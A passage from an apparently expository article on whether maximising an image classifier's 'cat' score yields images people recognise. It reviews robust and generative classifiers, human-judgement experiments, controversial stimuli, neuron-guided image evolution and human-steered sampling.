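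Chang Ortega and colleagues applied Langevin sampling, a kind of search, to each of these conflicting pictures and then checked how the same network classified the result. When α was 0.3 or higher, the sampling weakened the texture but kept the overall shape, and the network classified by shape more often. At α = 0 the sampling had almost no effect. This suggests that some generative training makes coherent objects score higher than patches of detail, which is necessary if the highest-scoring image is to be recognisable.

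The researchers also generated pictures from random noise. With α at 0.5, the samples became more coherent over the first several steps and then mostly stabilised. The researchers were sampling pictures in general rather than seeking the highest cat score, and they presented the samples as illustrations without asking people about them. The networks trained on ImageNet worked on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a separate pretrained network turned that code into pictures. Like the generators in the previous section, that network may account for some of the pictures' natural appearance.

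Diffusion models can also classify pictures. The experimenter adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it once with the label "cat" and once with "dog", and chooses the label that gives the more accurate result. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which generative classifiers relied more on shape than standard ones and made errors more like people's. Large diffusion-based classifiers also matched human errors on degraded photographs better than the mixed networks did.

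Those large models learned from more varied data and from language, so their advantage may have little to do with modelling pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite two further reasons for doubt. Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that diffusion models matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did. Wolff and colleagues (2026) found that removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduced part of the generative models' advantage. A classifier that never receives fine detail also cannot give static a high score, so this change might improve the search, as combining several resolutions might.

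### Retraining on human judgements of similarity

A network trained on labels learns which pictures are cats, but not that a cat is more like a fox than like a starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that uses a different kind of human judgement, in which people choose the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they respond more to background colour and texture.

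An existing collection contains millions of such judgements but only a few thousand pictures. A large model retrained directly on so few pictures soon overfits and loses much of what it learned in earlier training. The researchers therefore worked in three steps.

1. They froze a large pretrained vision model and trained a small extra component on the human judgements. The result became a teacher.
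2. The teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices about a million other pictures.
3. They retrained other vision models on the teacher's choices.

The retrained models agreed with people much more often on several tests of similarity, including a new set of odd-one-out judgements. They tended to be uncertain where people took longer to decide. They also got better at learning a category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar types of image.

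We can't infer from this that their most cat-like images would look better. The retraining changed how the model represents ordinary pictures, but no step penalised a high score for static. Two networks could place cats, foxes and starfish at the same distances from one another and still respond very differently to pictures that resemble none of them. But a network that groups animals by kind instead of by background should be less likely to fill a "cat" picture with the carpet that cats often sit on. Combining this retraining with adversarial training would be worth testing, since the two methods correct different faults.

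### The maximum that people have yet to see

None of the papers on these alternative classifiers reports the complete test, which is an unrestricted search for the highest-scoring image followed by an experiment on what people see in it.

| Classifier | Search reported | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Up to 500 steps from a photograph | Small changes to photographs |
| Joint energy model | Sampling from noise, without maximising a category's score | None of the generated pictures |
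| Diffusion model used as a classifier | None for a highest-scoring picture | Ordinary and altered photographs |
| Retrained on similarity judgements | None | Similarity between pictures |

The missing experiment would be easiest to run on the robust classifier, because Santurkar and colleagues released their code and models. An experimenter could start from grey, from static and from photographs of lorries, then raise the log-odds or the logit for "cat" until it stopped rising, with no limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. Starting from lorries would be especially informative, because any cat in the final picture would have to come from the classifier. People would then see all the results, including the lower-scoring ones, along with pictures made the same way for other animals.

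## Asking people what they see

The missing experiment needs human judges as well as a classifier. The experimenter is a poor judge of whether the picture resembles a cat, because many fooling images begin to make sense to someone who knows the label. Better judges know neither the target category nor how the picture was made. The experimenter also has to decide what to ask them.

### What to ask, and what counts as a pass

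Suppose a search for "cat" returns a patch of brown fur with no eyes, ears or legs. If people can write anything in answer to "What is this?", they may write "fur", "a rug" or "some animal", and hardly anyone will write "cat". If they have to choose between "cat" and "lorry", nearly everyone will choose "cat". If the choices are "cat", "dog", "rabbit" and "bear", they can only guess, and about a quarter will choose "cat". The share who answer "cat" therefore depends on how the question is asked, even when the image is the same.

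People choosing from a list of labels also can't give an answer that isn't on it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this by asking about each category separately. Their participants rated the probability that a picture contained each of ten things, including a cat and a horse, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent. They could give every category 0, or give two categories a high rating.

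Asking people to compare two pictures can detect effects too weak to notice in a single picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made two copies of a photograph that did not show a cat. They altered the first copy slightly to raise the networks' cat score and gave the second the mirror image of the same alteration. People could take as long as they liked to choose the more cat-like copy. Across four target categories and 396 participants, people chose the first copy about 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. So people respond a little to the patterns that change networks' scores, but both copies still looked like whatever the original photograph showed.

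The question "Is this a photograph of a real cat?" has a different drawback, because it tests realism as well as the concept. People would answer no for both the animal with three faces and a cartoon cat that everyone recognised. Asking them to describe anything wrong with the picture would separate the two cases.

| Question | Success by guessing | A reasonable pass |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this?", any answer allowed | Close to 0 | Most people write "cat" or a breed of cat |
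| Choose from 48 labels | 2.1% | "Cat" is chosen about as often as for cat photographs |
| Choose from two labels | 50% | Nearly everyone picks "cat", even against "fox" |
| Rate it as an example of a cat, from 1 to 7 | No fixed level | Ratings fall within the range for real cats |
| "Is this a photograph of a real cat?" | 50%, if half the pictures are | People say yes about as often as for real photographs |

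Every format needs comparison pictures, including cat photographs and score-maximising images for other animals. If 60 percent of people call the "cat" image a cat and 55 percent also call the "fox" image a cat, they are probably responding to fur or tending to say yes regardless of the image.

### How many judges, and how many images

Suppose ten people choose between "cat" and "lorry", and eight choose "cat". If they were all guessing, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers would be equally likely. Exactly eight "cat" answers occur in 45 of them, nine in 10 and ten in 1, so the chance of eight or more is

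(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

This is just above the 5 percent cutoff that many researchers use. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who would choose "cat" is also wide, from 44 to 97 percent. And an experimenter who tested 20 meaningless pictures this way would have about a two in three chance of getting eight or more "cat" answers for at least one of them.

Longer lists of labels make lucky agreement rarer, so a picture can beat chance even when few people choose the classifier's label. If ten people each chose from 48 labels, guessing would produce two or more "cat" answers less than 2 percent of the time. A picture that got two would do significantly better than chance, even though the other eight people thought another label fitted better.

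A study needs more than one image, however many judges it has, because searches from different starting points give different pictures, and people may recognise some much more easily than others. Suppose the share of people who would say "cat" varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A thousand judges could measure that share very precisely for one picture, but the result would still have a standard error of about 30 points as an estimate of the average for all such pictures. Using twenty pictures would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

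### The noise ceiling

People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If eight people out of ten call a picture a cat and two call it a fox, a model that has to give one answer can match at most 80 percent of them. Over many such pictures, a model with 78 percent agreement would be close to the ceiling.

Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they predict each person's answer from the majority of the other people. For the upper bound, they include the person's own answer in the majority. When ten people split eight to two, both methods give 80 percent. When they split five to five, the other nine people are always five to four against the person being predicted, so the lower bound is 0. Counting the tie as half right gives an upper bound of 50 percent.

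Another measure is how often two people agree. In the eight-to-two split, 29 of the 45 possible pairs give the same answer, or 64 percent. A model that matched individuals 64 percent of the time on such pictures would do as well as another person, though still below the ceiling of 80 percent.

### Guessing the machine's label

Two groups of psychologists disagreed about how well people understand fooling images, and much of their disagreement was about these choices. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected images from earlier work, including 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. They told participants that a machine had given these pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess which ones. In one version they instead asked "What is this?" and offered the same 48 labels. They recruited 200 people for each version,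 and analysed responses from between 161 and 185 people in each of the four versions that used these images.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
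|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Machine's label, from a list of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", from the same list | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |

Both columns of results are correct, but they measure different things. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so someone with two matches counts as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would count as above chance, because the measure also includes half of those with exactly one match. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

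The same knowledge can produce very different scores depending on how many labels people choose from. Suppose someone can narrow the 48 labels to ten that fit a picture's colours and shapes, always including the machine's, but can only guess among those ten. They would be right 10 percent of the time with the full list. With only the machine's label and one random alternative, they would be right about 90 percent of the time, because they would have to guess only when the alternative was one of the other nine plausible labels, which would happen about 19 percent of the time. Real participants choosing between two labels were right 74 percent of the time, so they were worse than this imaginary person at ruling labels out.

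Agreement averaged 10 percent but varied widely between images. An image that the network called a chain-link fence did look like one, and another, labelled "computer keyboard", contained repeating rectangles. But for 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. The network's label was the participants' most common choice for only about a quarter of the images. It was among their five most common choices for 63 percent, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign of general agreement.

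They also thought people were unlikely to have recognised most of the images spontaneously. They distinguished looking like something from looking as though it is that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier's label can't reflect this distinction because it is only the best fit among the available labels. The perfect-cat test therefore needs two standards for passing. An image that reminds people of a cat would show that the classifier had picked up something they associate with cats, but the 2019 argument requires an image that looks as though it is a cat.

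### Changing the alternatives and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 200 people in each. In the first, they paired ten of the 48 images with four labels each, including the machine's. For one group, the other three labels were random, while for the second group they named objects that shared a visible feature with the image. For an image with a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", the second group's alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

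People agreed with the network's label 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they were competing labels. Guessing would give 25 percent. The network was more than 99 percent confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the choice harder by offering the machine's second choice as an alternative. Dujmović and colleagues replied that when a network is that confident, its second choice is not necessarily the label people would find hardest to reject.

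In their next experiment, Dujmović and colleagues switched to images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, five for each category. They asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. New participants then labelled either the best or the worst image from ten categories, with random labels as the alternatives. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. In the perfect-cat test, a classifier's score may therefore not show whether a search has found an image that people can recognise.

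They also made new static images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network was more than 99 percent confident. This is close to the free search over pixels, but it stopped well short of a maximum. Participants saw three such images beside five photographs of the target category and chose the image that contained the target. They did no better than chance with images made for either of two networks, and there was no single image that they identified significantly more often than chance. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, people had matched static images to labels more often than chance, but an evolutionary algorithm had produced those images, and some contained a faint object near the centre.

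Zhou and Firestone also proposed a conjecture similar to the optimistic one of 2019. If the pattern in an image is visible and reliably fools several systems that recognise ordinary pictures as well as people do, then people will tend to judge that the image resembles its target. Dujmović and colleagues tested something similar with 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Whether the conjecture holds therefore depends on which alternatives people are given.

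Both sides' choices affected their numbers. When the alternative labels are random, people can score well from a vague resemblance. Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels partly by their own judgement, and before the experiment with 20 images they removed pictures that plainly showed their category. So neither their 28.5 percent nor Zhou and Firestone's 74 percent is a typical figure for fooling images. But the perfect-cat test should use competing labels. A photograph of a volcano would still look like a volcano beside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", so an image that people can't identify among such labels does not look like its category in the ordinary sense.

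The two groups also disagreed about what people's failures mean. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that some alterations are too fine for human eyes or computer screens, so missing them is little evidence about human concepts. Dujmović and colleagues answered that one algorithm had produced both images that people could decipher and images they couldn't, and that other attacks change an object's colour or pose in ways anyone can see. Poor eyesight is an even weaker explanation when people fail to see a cat in a score-maximising image, because an unconstrained search can push pixels to their limits, and the resulting static is easy to see.

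### Images that divide two models

People's answers about an image do little to distinguish between models that predict the same answers. A **controversial stimulus** avoids this problem because it is an image optimised so that two models confidently give it different labels. Any human answer therefore counts against at least one of them. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte explains that both models can be wrong, for example when people see nothing in the image.

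Golan and colleagues introduced the method. To make an image that classifier A calls a cat and classifier B calls a horse, they started from random pixels and used gradient ascent to raise

min[ P_A(cat), 1 − P_A(horse), P_B(horse), 1 − P_B(cat) ]

The score is the smallest of the four terms, so it is high only if A detects a cat and no horse while B detects a horse and no cat. The experimenter never has to say what the image really shows, whereas an adversarial example depends on the assumption that a small change has not altered the true category.

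Sixty participants rated images in a test of seven classifiers of small photographs. The images made for pairs of ordinary networks didn't look to people like any of the ten categories. Over the whole set, a joint energy model predicted people's ratings best, followed by robust classifiers, but on the controversial images alone it had no significant lead over them. No classifier reached even the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

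Ordinary test images can fail to reveal differences between models. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks of the same design on different tasks and asked 864 people to judge how different the two faces in each pair looked. With randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, the researchers could not distinguish the networks by how well they predicted people's judgements. With pairs of faces optimised to make the networks disagree, two networks did clearly worse than the other four, and the best networks fell further below the noise ceiling. Random faces can be enough if they vary more, since one network stood out on photorealistic faces that had not been optimised.

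### Robust classifiers and sixty people

Reznik and colleagues used the method to test whether robust classifiers put the boundaries between categories where people do. The images Golan and colleagues had made by setting robust classifiers against each other were often unrecognisable. Classifiers learn to tell objects such as lions and lorries apart, but they don't learn to tell objects from static, so unrecognisable images test their boundaries less directly. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the images that BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, can produce, so that their images would contain something that looked like an object.

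They used four robust classifiers, which make six pairs, and eight categories. Four were animals (lions, golden retrievers, tailed frogs and indigo birds) and four were vehicles (garbage trucks, race cars, military planes and container ships). The lion was the nearest thing to a cat. For each image they gave one classifier a target A and the other a target B, and searched for the generator input that minimised

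−log P₁(A) − log P₂(B)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. This sum is close to zero only when each classifier is nearly certain of its own target.

The search changed 130 numbers, of which 128 were the random inputs BigGAN turns into a picture and two set the mix of the two categories in it. The researchers kept the random inputs within roughly their usual range so that they would not be far from those used in training. They used simulated evolution, trying 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations. Because this method needs only the classifiers' outputs and not their gradients, it also works on a classifier that others can use but not inspect.

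For each pair of classifiers, the researchers kept three images for each of the 56 ordered pairs of categories, which gave 1,008 images across all the classifier pairs. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image had ten judges. For each image, they chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the images made with it. The majority answer of the other nine judges matched a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The classifiers did no better on images about which all ten judges agreed, where their agreement with people ranged from 45.3 to 54.5 percent. On answers that people had marked "certain", it ranged from 48.0 to 52.6 percent.

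These results look worse for the classifiers than they are. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches a person's answer, so their average agreement must be 50 percent, whatever people say. The four averages were 51.3, 50.8, 49.3 and 48.6 percent, and their mean is exactly 50. The same arithmetic applies to the unanimous images and the certain answers, so those figures are not additional evidence that classifiers in general disagree with people.

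The experiment could have detected a classifier that matched people much better than the others did. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences and who disagreed with each other as much as the real participants did. That classifier matched the simulated people's choices 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the time, even on images made so that it and the other classifiers would disagree. With real people, no classifier in any pair did significantly better than the other. So none of the four was much closer to people than the rest, but this comparison alone cannot show how far they all are from people.

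The agreement among people is more informative. For every pair of categories, the search found images on which the classifiers confidently disagreed but people mostly agreed. If all four classifiers had put their boundaries where people do, they could have disagreed only about images close to a boundary, and people would have been divided about those too. Over the whole set, the lower and upper bounds of the ceiling were 85.9 and 88.1 percent. With ten judges and two answers, the bounds differ only for images with a five-to-five split, so the 2.2-point gap implies that only about 4 percent of the images split people evenly.

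Classifiers that weren't used to make an image give the best estimate of the difference between classifiers and people, because the design doesn't force them to average 50 percent. The original four classifiers matched people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on images made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust classifiers on all 1,008 images. On average, these agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. This is a difference of 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. The best of the 17 agreed with participants 73.2 percent of the time.

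Two classifiers from this group agreed with each other only 67.2 percent of the time, no more often than a classifier agreed with a person. So the classifiers don't seem to share a single non-human concept of a lion. Much of the error appears to be specific to individual networks, which fits the much worse results on images that target a particular classifier. Searching for the image a classifier scores highest also targets that classifier, so testing the image on other networks could make the classifier look more human than it is.

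Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues also found no significant relation between agreement with people and the number of weights, accuracy on ordinary photographs or accuracy under attack. They attribute this to adversarial training giving no direct guidance on where a boundary should be for images far from natural ones. This is compatible with the finding that a robust network's gradient can be used to change what people see in a photograph, because a classifier can respond to some of the same changes as people without placing all its boundaries where they do.

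The 67.3 percent is not a general rate of agreement, because all the images were ones on which two robust classifiers already disagreed, and these are probably hard for other robust classifiers too. The researchers tested only classifiers trained against changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value, and had one trained copy of each. They did not train the classifiers, so they can't say whether a difference between them comes from the design, the training data or chance. People also had to choose one of two labels, so a picture could count as a lion because it looked slightly more like a lion than a garbage truck. The search could target an individual classifier but not an individual person, so it could not find similar weaknesses that a particular person might have.

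### Blends are not maxima

The images in this experiment mix two categories, whereas the perfect-cat test looks for an extreme example of one. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) studied more gradual mixtures in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, using a diffusion model to make 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit. They turned the captions "a duck" and "a rabbit" into lists of numbers and gave the model weighted averages of the two, with the rabbit's share running from 30 to 70 percent. People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture, and the researchers calculated the same choice from the probabilities that eight ImageNet classifiers assigned.

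The boundary is the mixture at which the two answers are equally common. People's boundary was close to the middle, but the classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" while the mixture still contained more duck. Most of them also switched more abruptly than people did. When an elephant replaced the duck, people's boundary was again closer to the middle than the classifiers' boundaries, although the classifiers were closer than before. Networks of quite different designs had similar boundaries.

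An image generated from an equal mixture of two captions may not look halfway between a duck and a rabbit, so people aren't necessarily right just because their judgments fall near the middle. The comparison between people and classifiers doesn't depend on this, because both judged the same images. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from how the classifiers learned or from quirks in generated images.

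A classifier can have its boundary in the right place without having a sensible maximum. The one-feature classifier with equal spreads had its boundary at x = 0, where cats and non-cats are equally common, yet its score had no maximum. A classifier with a misplaced boundary could also still have a perfect-looking cat at its maximum. So the robust classifiers' disagreements with people do not show that they would fail the perfect-cat test. The disagreements do show that human-like gradients near photographs are not enough to predict a pass.

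An older method, maximum differentiation, could combine the two kinds of test. Golan and colleagues describe it as changing an image to raise one model's response while holding another's fixed. An experimenter could raise classifier A's log-odds for "cat" as far as possible while holding classifier B's near zero, then swap the classifiers and repeat. The resulting images would be extreme examples of one category, and people could write what they saw without choosing from a list. If they wrote "cat" for the images that A scored highest but not for those that B scored highest, A's concept of an extreme cat would be closer to people's.

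## Running the same search on brains and people

An unrecognisable "cat" counts against a classifier only if the same search run on people would find a more recognisable one. If the image that people scored highest as a cat also looked strange, the strangeness of the classifier's image would not show that its concept differs from theirs.

In one sense people can't fail this test, because anyone who picks the most cat-like of all possible pictures has already judged it to be cat-like. The test is more informative when the score comes from something narrower than the person's considered opinion, such as one neuron's response or a judgment made after a very brief glance.

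Researchers can't run gradient ascent on a person's judgment, because the method needs a slope for each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, and nobody has a copy of a person's brain to calculate them from. An experimenter could change one number at a time and ask the person whether the picture now looked more like a cat. At two seconds per answer, a single step would take about 84 hours, and most of the changes would be invisible. Researchers have therefore used the responses of single neurons to guide the search, used networks as stand-ins for brains, or let people choose between a few pictures at a time.

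### Evolving images for a neuron

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe a closed loop, in which a neuron's responses to one set of pictures determine the next set.

1. A generator turns 20 lists of numbers, random at first, into 20 pictures.
2. The experimenter shows them to a monkey and records how strongly one neuron fires at each.
3. An evolutionary search keeps the lists whose pictures caused the most firing and varies them to make the next 20.

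The loop needs firing rates but not slopes. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on artificial networks, where they could compare its results with a large collection of photographs. For one classifier's goldfish output, the best of more than 1.4 million photographs scored 40.55. After 500 rounds, or 10,000 pictures, the loop had found a picture that scored 72.42. Searches from different random starts reached similar scores with different pictures, and in the later layers a blend of two of these pictures tended to score lower than either. The search space therefore seems to have several separate peaks.

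In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They called a neuron face-selective if faces raised its firing more than three times as much as other objects did. They selected 39 images evolved for face-selective neurons. These images drove the neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. For comparison, they used 47 images evolved for neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects.

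They then ran six online experiments on what people saw, with at least 25 responses per image.

| Task | Face photographs | Evolved for face neurons | Evolved for other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image in one word | "woman" 21%, "man" 15% | "monkey" 14%, "face" 4% | "monkey" 3%, "face" 2% |
| Choose from five categories | "face" 97% | "face" 44% | "face" 27% |
| Say which of two photographs it resembles more | Not tested | The face, 68% | The face, 56% |
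| Click on the mouth (0 means every click in one place) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| "Is there a face in this image?" | Yes, 94% | Yes, 19% | Yes, 11% |
| Rate its "faceness" from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The figures for the second and third tasks count only trials in which a face was one of the options. The images evolved for face neurons were a little more face-like than the others, but people rarely took them for faces. The generator was not the main reason, because when Bardon and colleagues used it to redraw photographs of faces, people saw a face 84 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 3.1.

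The face neurons fired more for natural pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved images produced as much firing as real faces, but people gave them ratings close to those of ordinary objects. This looks like extremal Goodhart in a brain, since the correlation found on natural pictures failed on the evolved ones.

These results don't establish that people fail the test too, because the neurons belonged to monkeys and the judges were people. Bardon and colleagues could not rule out that monkeys see the evolved images differently from people. The most common one-word description of the evolved images was "monkey", although photographs of monkey faces got ratings of at least 3, well above the evolved ones.

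A single neuron also doesn't correspond to a single concept. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a visual neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A face neuron is therefore more like a unit in the middle of a network than like the network's "cat" output. A large population of neurons could represent faces accurately even if each neuron also responds to other things.

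### Networks as stand-ins for the brain

Another approach is to fit a network to recorded neurons and then follow the network's gradient. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded macaques' responses to at least 10,000 photographs in each experiment. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to about ten recording sites and used it to design small changes to new photographs. They showed the macaques the altered photographs the next day.

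At one site, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, while altered ones produced an average of 514. The alterations were nearly invisible to the researchers. Some tests aimed to raise activity at several sites together, in chosen proportions. Activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, and four standard deviations cover roughly the whole range of normal responses. The network had predicted larger effects.

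So a picture can push part of the visual system well beyond its normal range and still look like the original photograph. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same percept, but they did not test what the monkeys saw. These neurons do affect perception, although a rise in their firing does not guarantee a matching change in what an animal sees. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate the visual cortex of two macaques, and the stimulation changed what the animals perceived in a recognition task.

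Robust networks are better than ordinary ones for designing images that produce a chosen level of firing in neurons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust and an ordinary version of the same network in two macaques. Both predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs to produce 11 levels of firing, from below the original response to above it. The correlation between intended and recorded firing averaged 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. Each average covers only five recording sites.

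The difference also appeared in a larger set of models. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a study that used ten networks and recordings from five macaques. The robust networks' images looked more like shapes, while the others' looked more like textures. Reznik and colleagues cite a fuller 2026 study by Prince and others that also found stronger control with robust networks.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but be of little use for controlling them. Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of the broad shapes in a picture, and fine detail has no effect. Among photographs, the strength of broad shapes has a standard deviation of 1 and that of fine detail only 0.01. A fitted model correctly gives broad shapes a weight of 1 but wrongly gives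 fine detail a weight of 3. If the two vary independently, the model's predictions for photographs still correlate above 0.999 with the neuron's responses, because fine detail hardly varies.

A search on the model, however, changes fine detail three times as much as broad shapes. For a step of length 1, the model predicts a rise of 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.32. If another method changed only the broad shapes, the model would still predict the response correctly. Wang and colleagues report that some real models behave this way. Images made by searching on these models don't drive neurons, but the models can predict which of another model's images will. A classifier might likewise be good at choosing the best cat from a set of plausible pictures but bad at producing one by gradient ascent.

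A study in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* used a model of human brain-scan responses to guide a diffusion model. In 12 new participants, the resulting images activated the targeted regions more selectively than natural images did. The diffusion model kept the images fairly natural, so the study doesn't show what an unrestrained search would produce.

### Changes that sway people's choices

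Images found by a search on machines can also be tested on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples that fooled many different networks, and found that these images also influenced people who had little time to look.

Veerabadran and colleagues measured the size of such effects. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered photographs and chose between the true category and the one the alteration was meant to suggest, such as dog and cat. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. People made more errors on these photographs than on controls, for which the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of the extra errors may have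 occurred because the alterations hid useful parts of the picture. Without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered cat and dog photographs, compared with 8.9 percent of the controls.

The comparisons between two copies of a photograph are better evidence. People chose the supposedly more cat-like copy slightly more often than chance. The researchers also tried alterations that pushed the two copies towards different wrong categories, such as cat and truck. People's choices moved 5 to 7 percentage points from an even split in the direction the networks predicted. When the alterations made a photograph more or less like its true category, the shift was 3 to 5 points. Larger alterations had larger effects, though none changed a pixel value by more than 16.

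Networks often changed their answer completely, so these are small effects, and they leave open where a much longer search would end.

Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yuan and others (2020) that links neurons to behaviour. Yuan's team trained a network to match monkeys' face neurons, then used it to push pictures towards a chosen category. Both people and monkeys responded as predicted, but the changes to the pictures were easy to see.

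### Exaggeration in whole animals

Long before anyone built an image classifier, Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed that birds could respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one. An oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own, and herring-gull chicks pecked eagerly at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks little like a parent's head apart from the colours and shape around the bill. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

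Learned preferences can also overshoot. In an experiment published in 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light but not at one of a slightly longer wavelength. The pigeons later pecked most at a light of about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food. This is peak shift, the same displacement that produced a mild caricature in the one-feature example.

People also respond well to some exaggeration. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey found in 1987 that people recognised caricatured line drawings of familiar faces faster than accurate ones, though they rated only slightly exaggerated drawings as the best likenesses. If the same is true of cats, the image people find most cat-like might have somewhat large eyes and pointed ears, but it would still show a single recognisable animal.

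The animal cases are less reassuring, but a bird that sits on a giant egg may not have mistaken it for a real one. Sitting and pecking show what triggers a response, so they are more like a neuron's firing rate than a person's considered judgment. The animal might not class the same things as eggs or parents if we could ask it.

### Letting people steer the search

Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths found a way to explore a person's idea of a category without calculating slopes. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, a computer shows someone the current picture, x, and a randomly altered version, x′. The person chooses the one that belongs better in the category, and the choice becomes the next current picture. Suppose that people choose the new picture with probability

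p(x′ | cat) / [p(x | cat) + p(x′ | cat)]

and that the computer is as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′. Once the chain has settled, it visits x in proportion to p(x | cat). Multiplying this by the chance of moving to x′ gives

p(x | cat) × p(x′ | cat) / [p(x | cat) + p(x′ | cat)]

Swapping x and x′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance. Therefore, in the long run, the chain visits each picture in proportion to how common it is in that person's idea of a cat.

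Sanborn and Griffiths used the method with stick-figure animals whose shapes depended on a few adjustable numbers. People's choices led to distinct figures for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. The method produces a sample of the figures a person considers cats, rather than only the most cat-like one.

Group votes would bring the search closer to a maximum. If each person favours one picture by two to one, a majority of nine independent voters will favour it by about six to one, so the chain would spend more time near the maximum.

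The result also depends on how people choose. In the stock-photo experiment, people's ratings followed evidence for a category more closely than they did density. If people choose the same way here, the chain will favour more exaggerated cats. The stick figures also limit the search, because no setting of their few numbers produces static or an animal with three faces.

Picbreeder's pictures could vary far more freely, yet its users still reached recognisable objects, while a classifier's choices led to fooling images. This is some evidence that a search guided by people gives better results. But users kept pictures they liked and could stop whenever they wished, so they were not searching for the highest possible score for one category.

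### Comparing the two maxima

If the picture people find most cat-like turns out to be odd, the perfect-cat test should compare it with the machine's. A fair comparison would use the same generator, starting pictures and number of rounds for both searches, with a panel of people choosing the pictures in one and a classifier in the other. New judges, not told which search produced which pictures, would then say what each winning picture showed and how alike the two sets were.

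This could reverse some results of the original test. Suppose people's search in the one-feature example ends at the mild caricature, x = 5/3. A classifier whose search also ends there matches people, even though its cat looks unusual. A classifier whose search ends at the average cat, x = 1, produces a more normal picture but matches people less well.

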